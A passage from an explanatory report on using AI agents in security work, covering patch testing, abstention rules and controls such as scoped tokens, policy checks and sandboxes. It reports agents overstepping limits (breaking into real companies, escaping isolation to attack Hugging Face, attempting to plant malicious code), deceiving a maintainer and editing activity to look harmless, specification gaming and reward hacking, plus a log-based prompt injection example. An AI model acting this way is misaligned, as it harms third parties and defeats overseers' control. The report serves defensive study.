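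Those rules still depend on a model, however. *TyPatch* distinguishes complete checkers, which a static analyser can run alone, from rules that locate candidates for a model to judge. The IBM rules are the second kind, which is why ten scans of Pillow gave ten different lists. A team that wants repeatable results on every code change needs a complete checker.

Even a complete checker covers only the pattern its author had in mind. If the bookshop's rule examines one line at a time, it will miss a command that the code assembles in one file and runs in another. It may also flag harmless commands, such as one that adds a fixed table name. The team should run the rule over all its existing code before letting it block anyone's work. Some flaws, such as the double refund, have no distinctive pattern, and an ordinary test will protect against them better than a rule.

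### Testing a repair twice

A repair can leave the flaw in place or break something else, so it needs a test for each. Snyk (2026) benchmarked models on about 150 flawed files in Python, JavaScript and Java, using a security test and a functional test. A model had to pass both on its first attempt, without seeing either test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on between 72.4 and 74.6 per cent of the files. Opus's success rate rose to 85.4 per cent when Snyk added relevant expert-written repairs from its own database to the prompt.

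Snyk sells that addition, and its own scanner had found all the flaws in the benchmark. Each flaw could also be fixed within a single file, so repairs to a large application would probably succeed less often. Snyk concludes that models have reached a plateau on this task, but results from three models of similar age aren't enough to establish that.

*Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) covers the related task of adapting an existing patch to another version of the same program. It reports the results of the two tests separately because a patch can pass one and fail the other. The best system's patches passed both tests in 36 of 45 cases.

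Passing both tests still doesn't show that a repair is complete. If the bookshop's developer rejects any search that contains "OR" in capital letters, the original attack fails and Taylor's order still appears. But database commands ignore capitalisation, so `' or '1'='1` still works. The repair of a flaw in telnetd, a remote login program, was also incomplete. That flaw gave attackers full control of the machine without a password, and Shakevsky and colleagues note that a second flaw, disclosed four weeks later, came from a weakness in the first repair.

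Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, measured how often a patch that stops one attack can still be bypassed, using 101 known flaws. One agent wrote an attack, a second agent patched the program until the attack failed, and the first agent then attacked the patched program. It succeeded in 41 of the 101 runs. The researchers didn't automatically check that the new attacks differed in substance from the old ones, so some may be variations on the same trick, but the patched program was still vulnerable either way.

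Each successful attack became another test that the patch had to pass. To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote separate attacks that neither agent saw, all of which the official repair blocks. Patches made in a single attempt blocked 78.1 per cent of them on average, and patches from the repeated contest blocked 84.7 per cent. The contest raised the average cost per flaw from $0.45 to $2.09. After it, only 76 of the 101 programs withstood every hidden attack. These figures are for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The larger GLM 5.2 reached 92.1 per cent.

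Official fixes can be incomplete too. In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library, added a check to stop archives from writing files outside the folder where the user unpacks them. The check tested whether the file's path began with the folder's path. But `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also begins with `/tmp/x/target`, so an attacker could write to a neighbouring folder whose name started with the target folder's name. The developers fixed this more than nine years later.

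Iranmanesh and colleagues also guarded against false successes. Any attack on a program that no longer starts will fail, so they counted a test that couldn't run as inconclusive and gave no credit for it. The harness undid any changes the patching agent made to the tests or the attacking agent made to the program.

The IBM pipeline handles broken programs differently, by removing the patch after the test and checking that the attack works again. All 23 patches in its trial passed, but 12 were for practice programs. The researchers also relied on the agents' own transcripts of the results instead of rerunning the tests, so checking the model's work depended partly on the model itself.

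Human reviewers find mistakes that automatic checks miss. Zhang and colleagues gave two patching agents the known attacks from the AI Cyber Challenge. Experts rejected 20 of the 53 patches from Claude Code that had passed every automatic check, and 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent. Some patches limited how many times a loop could run but didn't correct the fault that made it run forever. One stopped an image program from crashing but gave edges the wrong colours. The models date from 2025, but the weakness in the checks doesn't depend on the model. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) also notes that when a patch blocks a known attack, the flaw may remain reachable by another route. The competition's organisers also reviewed patches by hand after the contest, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

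### Withholding an uncertain response

Incident response is harder to test than a repair, because nobody wants to learn on the live network whether disconnecting a server helps. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, propose a rule for deciding when to withhold a model's advice. They call an action hallucinated if it doesn't shorten the expected time to recovery. Patching a flaw that doesn't exist would qualify, and so would shutting down an unrelated server. Their system plans one action at a time:

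1. The model proposes several candidate actions.
2. For each candidate, the model predicts how much longer the recovery would take afterwards.
3. The software calculates how closely these predictions agree.
4. If the agreement is above a threshold, the software selects the action with the shortest predicted time.
5. Otherwise it abstains. It obtains feedback on that action from an expert or a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network), adds the feedback to the prompt and starts again.

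With *N* candidates, predicted times *T*ᵢ and an average prediction *T̄*, the agreement is

λ = exp(−(β/*N*) × Σᵢ (*T*ᵢ − *T̄*)²).

λ equals 1 when all the predictions are the same and approaches 0 as they spread out. The constant β sets how quickly λ falls. Suppose someone has attacked the bookshop's database, and the model proposes isolating the database server, blocking the attacker's address or updating the firewall. If it predicts remaining times of 10, 12 and 11 for these actions, and β is 0.9, then λ is about 0.55. If it predicts 5, 60 and 120, λ is practically zero.

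The threshold in the experiments was 0.9, so the system would abstain in both cases. If the three predictions are whole numbers, they have to be identical to reach this threshold, because a difference of 1 in a single prediction lowers λ to 0.82.

To choose the threshold, the team collects *n* past cases in which the selected action was hallucinated and sorts their λ scores from lowest to highest. If κ is the largest acceptable chance of letting a hallucinated action through, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − κ), rounded up. With 100 cases and κ at 5 per cent, this is the 96th score. The score of a new hallucinated case is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 gaps below, between and above the old scores. Five of those gaps are above the threshold, so the chance that the action passes is 5/101, just under 5 per cent.

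This guarantee limits the share of hallucinated actions that pass, but the share of passing actions that are hallucinated also depends on how many good actions pass. Suppose the model selects 200 hallucinated actions, of which 10 pass. If 400 good actions also pass, about 2 per cent of the passing actions are hallucinated. If the threshold is so strict that only 10 good actions pass, half of the passing actions are hallucinated.

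The proof also assumes that old and new cases are independent and come from the same distribution, which a new type of attack could easily violate. It covers only one set of candidates, but the system tries again whenever it abstains. If the model kept proposing hallucinated actions, three independent attempts would have up to a 14 per cent chance of letting one through. A further proof that the system will eventually reach a good action needs stronger assumptions, including that the model weighs evidence as an ideal statistician would.

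Hammar and colleagues tried the system on 25 incidents from four public datasets, using a small model they had trained for incident response. The system needed an average of 12.0 actions to recover, compared with 16.2 for the best of three larger general models. Without abstention, the share of hallucinated actions rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. The researchers counted actions rather than minutes, so the comparison leaves out time spent waiting for feedback.

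This check depends on the model more than the others here do. Its threshold is fixed, but the model makes the predictions, so three confident predictions that are wrong in the same way will pass. It makes more sense as a way to decide when to consult an expert than as a reason not to.

### Fixing the format of the answer

The simplest control restricts what the model can output. A SOC might require a verdict of "harmless", "malicious" or "unclear", followed by the number of a log entry. As the model generates each token, the software running it can rule out any that would break this format. The harness then doesn't have to interpret free-form text, and the verdict field can't contain an extra command.

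A properly formatted finding can still be false. The AI Cyber Challenge included 13 reports in SARIF, a standard format for the output of static analysis tools. All were valid SARIF, but five described flaws that didn't exist. Two of the teams that let a model judge the reports got 10 and 9 of the 13 right. Three others relied mainly on working attacks, which can only confirm a report, so they had no way to reject the false ones. One of these teams mistakenly matched its attacks to two of the false reports.

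A fixed format is still useful because it makes other checks possible. If the model has to give the number of a log entry, ordinary software can confirm that the entry exists and includes the right account. The permitted answers also need to include an option like "unclear" so that the model isn't forced to guess.

### Clean reports, unprovable alerts and shared mistakes

A clean result means only that a particular test found nothing. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) compared several checking tools on short C++ programs. Of the 4,962 programs they could compile and test, tools that watch a program while it runs flagged 657. A bounded model checker, which reasons mathematically about all possible inputs, flagged 1,280. Only 120 programs appeared on both lists, a Jaccard overlap of 0.07. Either method alone would have passed hundreds of programs that the other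 flagged.

The model checker's approval is also limited, because the tool followed each loop for at most ten rounds and would miss an error on the eleventh. Of the 8,918 programs in the study, it found a violation in 2,058 and cleared 1,501. It gave no conclusive result for the remaining 5,359, mostly because it ran out of time or couldn't read the code. A dashboard that marked every program without a detected violation as safe would have shown more than four times as many safe programs as the tool cleared.

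Many alerts, such as the 3 a.m. login from Lisbon, have no executable proof. Software might confirm that the account had never used that device before, but it could not determine who logged in.

A test can also contain the same mistake as the code it checks, especially if the same model wrote both. Suppose a model repairs the bookshop by rejecting apostrophes, on the false assumption that every SQL injection needs one. It then writes a test that sends an apostrophe, and the test passes. But if the shop also looks up orders by number, and the command has no quotation marks around that number, an attacker can still inject SQL by typing `1 OR 1=1`, which contains no apostrophe. In *PoC-Gym*, a model wrote both the goal of each attack and the check for its success, which may have contributed to the false successes.

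Model-written checks can work better than this. *SmartPoC* also has a model write them, and experts agreed with more than 98 per cent of the flaws it confirmed. Using a different model for the test may help, although the three models that translated the C function all made the same mistake. It is safer to try the checker on code with a known flaw and on a repaired copy, and then have someone read the checker. Shakevsky and colleagues organise the work this way, with people reviewing a small set of test environments and checkers instead of every suspected flaw. For the bookshop, that would mean reading a few lines of test code once, and an experienced reviewer would probably ask about the order numbers.

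## How models exceed the task they were given

The tests in the bookshop example check what a model reports and what it changes in the code, but not everything else it does. An agent could copy real customers' orders to its own machine, use them to demonstrate the SQL injection flaw, and still pass.

An agent can exceed its task by taking a harmful shortcut to its assigned goal, by using access the task doesn't require, or by following instructions an outsider planted in material it reads (prompt injection). These often overlap, and the largest incident of 2026 involved something close to all three.

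### Why scope is hard to state

Suppose the bookshop's owner asks an agent to find out whether an outsider can read customers' orders. With a command line and an internet connection, the agent could attack a test copy of the shop, the live shop or the courier company that holds the delivery addresses. It could also email an employee and ask for a password. Any of these might answer the owner's question. A human tester would probably realise that the courier is off limits, and would ask if unsure.

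The owner can write down only the limits that come to mind, and it is easy to miss one. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives an example from training. An agent had to publish a post on a test social media site, and the post's "updated" time had to show a particular date and time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the test machine and changed the time directly. The training process rewarded the agent because the time was correct, and such rewards make a model more likely to behave the same way again. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that later led the attack on Hugging Face.

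Written limits don't always work. Happe and colleagues found that some models attacked machines that their instructions had excluded. Instructions make an agent less likely to exceed its task, sometimes much less likely, but they don't guarantee that it won't.

### Shortcuts to the stated goal

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking classes at an Australian gym. The agent also altered the gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) treats this as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended.

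The booking benefited the user but harmed the gym and the other customer. An approval request might not have protected them, because it would have gone to the user, who stood to benefit. The same problem arises in security work whenever an agent interacts with a supplier's or customer's systems.

Agents can also take more mundane shortcuts. If a SOC manager tells an agent to clear the alert queue by Friday, it can close every alert without investigating them. If a developer tells an agent to make the security scan pass, it can exclude the flawed file from the scan instead of fixing it.

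The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, covers 122 runs of a cyber security challenge, carried out on simulated networks in July 2026 with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents left the agreed scope and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

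Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These rates are a poor guide to other settings because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused.

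AISI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to a faulty prompt, which in some runs led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI also cites the lack of an instruction not to deceive real people, and says it had not been clear that models with safety training needed one.

### Access wider than the task needs

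Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during six of the 141,006 evaluation runs the company reviewed. The prompts asked the models to find a hidden piece of data and set no limits on where to look. They also told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helps it test models, had left the connection open.

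In four of the runs, the fictional target's name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

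The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs and continued. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The research model stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better, but three uncontrolled cases can't establish that, and Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, did badly in AISI's tests.

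Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the facts mostly support it. The models had instructions to attack something and a false assurance that nothing around them was real. Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope.

Nobody knew the connection was open, so the problem was also hard to notice. The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic found it in late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected anything. A SOC could make the same mistake by giving an agent an old administrator account and assuming the account could only read logs.

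Anthropic's rate was about 1 in 23,500 (six runs in 141,006), and AISI's was about 1 in 12. The two rates are not comparable because Anthropic counted only break-ins across many different evaluations, while AISI counted every unsanctioned action in one difficult challenge where agents were free to use the internet.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection resembles the SQL injection flaw in the bookshop, but language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query that fixed it. The model receives its instructions, the analyst's question and the evidence as one sequence of tokens. The harness can label each part, and developers can train a model to ignore commands that appear in evidence, but the model learns only a tendency to ignore them.

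Attackers write some of the text that a security tool reads, including emails, files and parts of an organisation's own logs. Suppose someone tries to log in to the bookshop and, instead of a username, types a sentence saying that this internet address belongs to the shop's own testers and should be added to the list of trusted addresses. The login fails, but the log records the sentence. A signature-based tool only compares it with known patterns, whereas an agent reading the log may treat it as an instruction.

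The damage depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only write summaries might wrongly describe the attacker as a tester, but it would not exceed its scope. One that can edit the list of trusted addresses might let the attacker in, even if the owner's request was clear and the agent needed that access for its job. In that case, fixing the request or the access would not have helped.

Injected text can also come from another agent. In AISI's tests, an agent tried to plant malicious instructions where other organisations' AI tools might find and follow them. This is evidence that agents will attempt prompt injection, but it doesn't show that the attempts succeed. ASD (2026) lists prompt injection among the risks of systems that combine autonomy, tools and operational privileges, as a SOC's response agent usually does.

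### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each give an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit the flaw and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, using several models. The events that followed involved two of these models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

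METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI also meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another, although they could install software through an internal service. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

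The agents bypassed these technical limits. From 8 July they communicated on an improvised message board and reached the internet. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The prototype powered about 95 per cent of the agents involved.

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, so agents looked there for material about their tasks. They found users' credentials already exposed on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first disclosure that the agents also used four accounts on four other services.

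Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way. They included these programs unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join the board.

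METR found that many of the agents searched Hugging Face for information about an automated scorer, whereas OpenAI had first said that they were looking for the test solutions. The agents had worked out how to obtain the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check their methods as well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its version of the test made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

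The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One described it as "potentially outside intended scope" but continued because the attack might achieve the goal. Another gave the reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already using the board quickly joined the attack.

A few agents showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's servers. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, a second vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. But METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

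Messages from other agents also changed what agents were trying to do. In one case, an agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This is close to prompt injection because the message came from an agent with no authority over the task, although no human attacker wrote it.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) concluded in July that the models in both companies' incidents had stayed focused on their assigned evaluations and had no independent goals. However, METR later found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some spent their time on projects that served the group. The agents were still trying to beat the benchmark, but many were no longer working on the task OpenAI had given them.

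METR's account has limits too. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse the transcripts. METR expects that it missed some errors in the analysis.

### Detection and consequences

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure. The staff connected the two incidents on 20 July, and OpenAI announced the connection the following day.

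The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised its models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Later reports suggest a longer delay, with agents on the internet from 8 July, twelve days before OpenAI made the connection.

OpenAI stopped the evaluation, rebuilt the affected systems and shut down the prototype. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models. It says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data. Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation, had to investigate a break-in and replace stolen credentials as a result.

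### An exceptional test or a missed warning

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier. The prototype was never meant for release, the filters were off, and many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI later measured how readily models attack systems outside the scope of ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of its level under the simpler test instructions when models used the instructions and harness from Codex, its commercial coding agent. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary and come from the company responsible, but the reduction would be substantial even if the exact figure turned out to be wrong.

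The other reading puts more weight on what people at OpenAI already knew. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal software service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They blocked the methods they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

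OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response hadn't understood the significance of the message board. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Before this change, the monitoring had worked at least twice, but the evaluations continued.

Both readings are sound, but the first is less reassuring for security teams than for other customers. A company that uses a model to write marketing copy normally keeps all the provider's safeguards. Security teams often need some of them relaxed, as Hugging Face discovered when commercial models refused to analyse its logs. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, report that OpenAI then gave Hugging Face access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on cyber work. This is reasonable help for a defender, but it removes one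 of the differences between ordinary use and the test that went wrong. The team can still keep the harness and instructions that made breaches rarer.

GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack is also evidence that this behavior isn't limited to experimental models. Its agents did much less than the prototype's, but one copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

In its response on 24 July, ASD drew on both readings. It stressed that the test did not reflect normal deployment and that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence. It also warned organisations not to assume that agents "will always behave as intended", and recommended starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. ASD and its partners had given broadly the same advice in May.

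OpenAI's technical report says that on 19 July, agents using an internal model other than the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol regained administrator access to the internal software service. The model belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next model, but had different final training and was not intended for release. OpenAI has since cited both the incident and Astra's capabilities as reasons for strengthening the safeguards on its research systems.

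### How small risks add up

An agent that is unlikely to leave its scope on any one action can still be likely to do so eventually, because it takes so many actions. If the actions are independent, the formula for repeated scans also applies to them. With a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving the scope on each action, the chance of leaving it at least once in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

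| Chance per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions | 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A thousand actions is not many for an agent, since one that takes 20 actions per alert reaches that total after 50 alerts. The Decoder cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, so the attacking agents together averaged 1,000 actions roughly every three and a half hours.

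In the table, a hundredfold cut in the chance of a breach per action, from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent, reduces the risk over 1,000 actions from 63 to 1 per cent. If a SOC then runs the agent on a hundred times as many alerts, the risk returns to 63 per cent. However, the formula counts every breach equally, even though opening an unnecessary file is much less serious than breaking into another company.

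Real breaches aren't independent. If each action had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leaving the scope, an agent that took 1,000 actions on a task would have about a 63 per cent chance of leaving it at least once. Suppose instead that nine out of ten tasks carry no risk, and that on the tenth, which has no permitted solution, each action has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the scope. With 1,000 actions on each task, the average chance per action is still 0.1 per cent, but the risk for a randomly chosen task is only about 10 per cent, because the agent will almost certainly leave the scope on the tenth task and never on the others. The ExploitGym figures suggest a pattern like this, because a fifth of the tasks accounted for nearly all of the discussion on the message board. The chance per action may also rise as an agent runs out of permitted approaches.

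A trial on easy tasks would therefore make an agent look safer than it is. A security team can instead build a closed laboratory network, set a task that has no permitted solution, place a tempting decoy machine outside the stated scope, and count the runs in which the agent touches it. If about 300 runs produce no breach, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the breach rate on that task is below 1 per cent. The team should also give the agent an acceptable way to report that it can't complete the task, because OpenAI names the lack of such an option as one of the main causes of the July incident.

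## Limiting what the model can do

Giving an agent an acceptable way to report failure limits its behaviour, and the written task should include this option. The other safeguards mostly enforce the written task, so a team should write the task first.

### Writing down the task

Consider again the agent investigating the accounts laptop that ran a disguised script. An instruction to "find out what happened" leaves almost everything open. A fuller version would specify:

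- Permitted systems: the laptop's logs, its users' login records and the threat-intelligence database.
- Permitted actions: reading those sources, running the script in a test environment and asking to disconnect this laptop.
- Duration: two hours.
- Stopping conditions: the agent reaches a finding, makes 200 tool requests, has three requests refused in a row, or reports that it can't reach a finding with the access it has.

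Anything not on the list is forbidden, so the author doesn't have to predict every bad action an agent might try. The bookshop's owner couldn't have predicted them all.

Such lists are harder to write for agents than for ordinary programs. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its function requires, but a model has no single function. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that a model in effect "represents all possible programs at once", and that existing work on enforcing access rules doesn't solve how to write them. It suggests inferring the rules from the user's request or having administrators write them. A SOC can reasonably have administrators write them, because it repeatedly investigates the same few kinds of incident and can reuse a template for each.

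The limit on refusals exists because an agent that is refused an action usually looks for another way to do it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents do this by design. Claude Code's automatic mode has a similar limit. It goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

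Even with a good list, an agent can do more than it was asked. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did this without leaving the permitted workspace. The laptop agent could likewise compile a history of the finance director's travels using only the login records. Restricting it to the past week's logins would help, but someone would still have to review what it did with them.

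### Credentials for a single task

An agent that uses an employee's account has all of that employee's access, and its actions appear in the logs as the employee's. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise giving each agent its own identity with its own cryptographic keys, and refusing access to any agent or key missing from a central register.

When the SIEM opens a ticket about the laptop, the harness can request a token, a piece of data that proves what its holder may do. This token covers the three listed sources and expires after two hours. The log server checks the token's signature, permissions and expiry time before answering each request. The harness, not the model, should attach the token to each request, so that the model never sees it and a prompt injection can't make the model reveal it. The NCSC, in advice republished by New Business, also recommends using temporary credentials where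 possible and withdrawing any elevated access after the task.

Like other credentials, an approval can be stolen or reused. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system with four parts: a planner that drafts actions, a gate that applies fixed rules, an executor that runs approved actions and an auditor that reviews the records. In the first version, the gate checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace it and run the replacement. To prevent this, Jing recorded a digital fingerprint of the file at approval and checked the file against it just before execution.

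Another version blocked only 77.8 per cent of attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval valid for a single use raised this to 100 per cent. Testing revealed both faults, which design reviews had missed. In a SOC, an approval to disconnect the accounts laptop on Monday should not work for the payroll server, or for the same laptop on Tuesday.

### Enforcing the limits in ordinary software

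An access token that allows changes to the firewall usually allows bad changes as well as good ones. A separate policy check can examine the details of each request before the harness carries it out.

Telling a model the rules is a poor substitute for limiting what it can do. Jing instructed three models to require explicit approval for dangerous operations and had them judge 150 cases five times each. They allowed 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations. One model took the words "please execute this" as approval and allowed every dangerous operation, while the other two asked for confirmation even of legitimate deletions. Even with the temperature at zero, repeated runs of the same case agreed only between 48.7 and 71.3 per cent of the time.

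In *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026), two models drafted response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial company's SOC, whose rules required approval before isolating a machine or restoring it to service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke these rules in 36 per cent of its plans when its prompt left them out, and in 87 per cent when its prompt included them. GPT-5.2's rate fell slightly when the rules were included, from 54 to 47 per cent. The researchers don't establish why Claude got worse, but the result was stable when they repeated the test.

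The researchers then passed every plan through a fixed program that removed unapproved actions. It removed 466, mostly premature restorations, and no plan lost a step that the SOC's analysts had also taken. But the researchers inferred approvals from the analysts' recorded tasks, not from approval logs, and the published counts imply that every removed action was one the analysts hadn't taken, so the test could hardly have recorded such a loss.

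*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on lost work. Its policy lists the tools an agent may use and the permitted values for each. For the accounts laptop, it might allow a disconnect request only when the machine's name matches, so a request to disconnect the payroll server would fail whatever led the model to make it. Since an investigation can legitimately lead somewhere new, a language model may propose changes to the policy. A logic solver (a program that can prove whether one set of rules permits anything another doesn't) then compares the old and new versions. A narrower policy takes effect immediately, but a broader one needs approval. Only 6 per cent of updates in the main test needed approval.

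On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted prompt injections, a policy limiting what the agent could do reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On another benchmark, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents completed about as many tasks as before on both. These results assume an approver who accepts every broader policy. When a person reviewed each one, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. The main agent was GPT-4o, which is old and easy to hijack. Claude Sonnet 4 was already much more resistant, and the policy reduced the share of successful attacks on it from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent.

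Jing's system blocked more useful work, refusing 11.1 per cent of harmless tasks, but it cut the attack success rate from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent. Its test was also harsher because Jing assumed an attacker already controlled the agent and was disguising forbidden commands. An organisation that expects only stray injections could accept a looser policy than one worried about an agent that actively works around its limits.

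Such checks add little delay. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), each took about 40 milliseconds, and enforcing the policy cut the success rate of attempts to gain extra privileges from 99.5 per cent to zero, although the tools were simulated.

A permission check is only as dependable as the information it uses. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model sort tools into categories such as deleting or sending, then applied fixed rules to each category. When the study simulated banning one category at a time, 14 per cent of the tools that should have been blocked got through because the model had mislabelled them. When the model reclassified ten deliberately difficult tools, it gave five of them different action labels. An agent in a security operations centre may have only a few dozen tools, so a person can label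 them instead.

Policies on tool use also cover only the agent's actions, not the text it writes. If an attacker's email leads the agent to describe a break-in as a routine test, the summary doesn't violate the policy.

### Isolating execution

An agent that is allowed to run a script can effectively do whatever the script does. A sandbox, a closed environment in which programs run, limits the damage because the operating system controls which files and networks they can reach. The agent could run the disguised script on a virtual machine with no network connection or company data, and the harness would delete the machine afterwards.

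In Jing's test, adding a sandbox to an otherwise identical system reduced the attack success rate from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent. An attacker can write a command that deletes a protected file in many ways, such as by abbreviating the file name or using another programming language, and a rule that looks for suspicious text will miss some of them. The sandbox blocks the deletion however the command is written.

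Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxes can also be misconfigured. Anthropic found that models in a supposedly closed evaluation had internet access. To catch such errors, a team can have a small program inside the sandbox try to reach an outside address every time the sandbox starts, and cancel the task if the program connects.

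An agent that disconnects real machines has to act outside its sandbox. The team can give it a single way to do so, such as a function that accepts a machine's name and a reason, and check each request against policy before it takes effect.

### Separating reading from acting

The model that reads an attacker's email doesn't need access to the tool that disconnects machines. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving agents separate roles, including a "Reader" and an "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them.

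*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a strict way to limit what a model can do, called the dual-LLM pattern. A planner model has the tools but never sees untrusted content, and a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. Suppose the planner needs to check a link in a suspicious email. It has the quarantined model extract the link, and the harness stores it under a label such as LINK-1. The planner then requests a look-up of LINK-1 without seeing the address. If the email also contains an instruction to disconnect the payroll server, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it has no tool for disconnecting the server.

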